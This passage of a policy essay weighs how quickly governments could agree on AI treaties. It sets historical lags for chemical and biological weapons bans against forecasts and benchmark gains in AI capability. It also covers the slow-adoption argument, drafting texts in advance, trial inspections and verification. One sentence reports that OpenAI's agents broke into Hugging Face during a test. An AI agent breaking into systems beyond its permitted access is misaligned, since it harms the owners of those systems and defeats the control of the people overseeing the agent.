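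The institute's panel may underestimate the pace of progress. It forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. The panel also answered six months before METR estimated the acceleration at Anthropic.

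Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's definition requires an AI that is on sale at a reasonable price. A company could reach Lifland and colleagues' milestone privately and at great expense, but its AI would have to be more skilled than the institute requires, beating the very best experts at virtually everything.

### How the choices change the answer

If AI can automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027, all six dates in the table are too late, the earliest by about a year. If the expert panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are right, the four dates between 2028 and 2039 are early enough and the two after 2100 are not. The rules could therefore arrive 22 years early, assuming the 6-year lag, the 2022 start and the 2050 median, or about eighty years late, assuming the 82-year lag, the 2026 start and the 2027 forecast. By the panel's figures, even rules that arrived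 in 2039 would have about a one-in-five chance of being too late.

Counting from November 2022 or July 2026 also gives earlier end dates than a closer comparison would. The 6-year lag began when Britain presented a full draft treaty, and no government presented one for AI in either month. If a government did so in mid-2027, the same lag would end in 2033. The other two lags began with the gas attack at Ypres, which caused mass casualties. Neither ChatGPT's release nor the break-in did, so on a strict reading those two lags have not yet begun for AI.

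The 13-year lag ends with a ban on use, and an equivalent ban for AI would leave companies free to build any system they liked.

The table is an illustration, not a prediction. The lags come from two kinds of weapon, each with its own politics, and there is no reason to expect AI to repeat them. The forecasts are for capabilities, not harm, which could come earlier or much later. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so their date would no longer apply if a treaty did so.

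The example is more useful for showing how fast governments would have to act if the short forecast is right. A treaty effort that began in July 2026 would have about seventeen months to produce a rule in force by the end of 2027. The BWC took four times as long to go from its first draft to entry into force. The Hague declaration took effect the year after governments agreed to it, but it required almost nothing of them. The Australia Group was about as quick because it did not need a treaty.

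### What thirteen months can change

A delay of a year matters more when a technology is changing quickly. One measure of AI's pace is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Half of the 240 had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

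In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best score of 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier.

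Better models account for only part of the increase. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise its work. They allowed the strongest model $150 per project. These test conditions matter to a researcher comparing models, but less to a government, which has to deal with whatever people can do with the models they have.

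The score also can't keep growing at this rate, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The best agent still fails at most projects, and skill at freelance work is not itself dangerous. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the latest result "a large and important gain" but finds the model no better than a cheaper one for most everyday purposes.

Even so, thirteen months is short for diplomacy. The CWC took about four times as long just to go from signature to entry into force. If negotiators had agreed in October 2025 on special rules for any AI that could do a tenth of these projects, the limit would have been four times the best score at the time. A model would still have passed it by the following summer, probably before most parliaments had voted on the treaty. Governments would need to update such limits much faster than the CWC's members added Novichoks to their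 lists.

### If institutions set the pace

The best reply to this is that a capability in a laboratory changes little until people use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that use lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields. If they are right, a rule introduced in 2035 or 2039 could still precede most of the effects it is meant to control, even if the short forecast of capabilities is correct.

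Tests at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give this view some support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models averaged 65 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two newest. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the model that can complete 41 per cent of freelance projects.

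But organisations sometimes adopt a technology before it is safe. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard it. This weakens the argument from slow adoption, because critical infrastructure is where one would expect the most caution. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that the warning supports their main recommendation, to make society more resilient to AI's failures and misuse. Governments can start on that without waiting for a treaty.

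Some harms also do not require wide adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital without the hospital changing how it works. Rivalry can speed up institutions too. Britain first used chlorine at Loos, five months after Germany had used it at Ypres. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that in the Second World War, armies that had never made gas part of their preferred way of fighting held back from using it. That is a good example of institutional inertia preventing harm, but it came only after gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

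The slow-adoption argument is hardest to apply to AI research, because the companies that build the systems are also the first to use them. Lifland and colleagues' forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research in this way. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. The two groups therefore disagree about how soon AI can do open-ended research, which further tests can largely settle.

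Another drawback of slow institutions is that the habits that delay the use of AI in hospitals can also delay governments in agreeing on a treaty. Kapoor and colleagues accept that institutions need serious reform and that slowing change can provide more time. On balance, their argument implies that governments have more time to regulate AI in medicine and most other work, but little extra time to deal with cyberattacks. For automated AI research, any extra time depends on the results of those tests.

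### What could shorten the lag

Diplomats and companies can use the time before a political opening to prepare for it. Some methods that seem to have helped with chemical and biological weapons could be applied to AI now.

There is fairly good evidence that drafting texts in advance speeds up the final stage of a negotiation. In 1925 delegates signed the Geneva Protocol less than two weeks after Burton suggested reusing the article from the failed Washington treaty. In 1971 the superpowers produced identical drafts of the BWC about four months after Moscow changed its position, and Britain had already proposed a text. But having a draft does not make governments want a treaty, and the League of Nations' work on a possession ban went unused for almost forty years. Still, drafting takes few resources, and lawyers could prepare rules for the most capable AI systems while governments are unwilling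 to discuss them.

Trial inspections have a mixed record. The global chemical industry endorsed a ban after the first trials for the CWC, but relations between the superpowers were also improving, so it is hard to say how much time the trials saved. The trial visits for the BWC protocol did not prevent its rejection. For AI, a company could let outsiders practise counting chips and checking training records at one data centre. This would at least test whether inspectors can do this work without learning trade secrets, a question governments would otherwise have to argue about in the negotiations.

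Unilateral renunciation worked once, under favourable conditions. The BWC opened for signature 29 months after Nixon gave up biological weapons, but his advisers thought the weapons were useless, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its own. Britain's earlier renunciation prompted no treaty, and the United States resumed making chemical weapons the same year the Soviet Union said it had stopped. So the evidence that rivals will follow when one side gives up something valuable is weak. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. AI companies would find it much easier to renounce things they don't want to sell, such as help with biological weapons.

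Insiders such as Pasechnik and Mirzayanov have been very good at exposing secret programmes. Their cases are only indirect evidence that legal protection would have brought them forward sooner, because no one offered it while they were still at work. Their disclosures also shortened the time it took to discover a violation, but did not shorten the time it took to agree on a ban. AI is an easier case in one way, since many of the people who would notice a violation work for private companies in countries whose parliaments could protect them with an ordinary law.

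Rushing a treaty is risky because the easiest way to finish one quickly is to leave out inspections. The BWC's negotiators left them out, and a senior insider first told the West about the Soviet programme 17 years after the treaty was signed. If governments signed an AI treaty in 2028 and a violation stayed hidden for as long, the other parties would learn of it in 2045, just before the superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms top professionals. Adding inspections later may not work either. The BWC's parties have been trying to do so since 1991 without success.

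A treaty without verification can still be worth having when nobody gains much by cheating, as with an agreement to keep weapons advice away from terrorist groups. It would be a much worse way to limit the most capable AI systems, because a government that secretly broke the limits could gain a decisive lead over those that kept to them.
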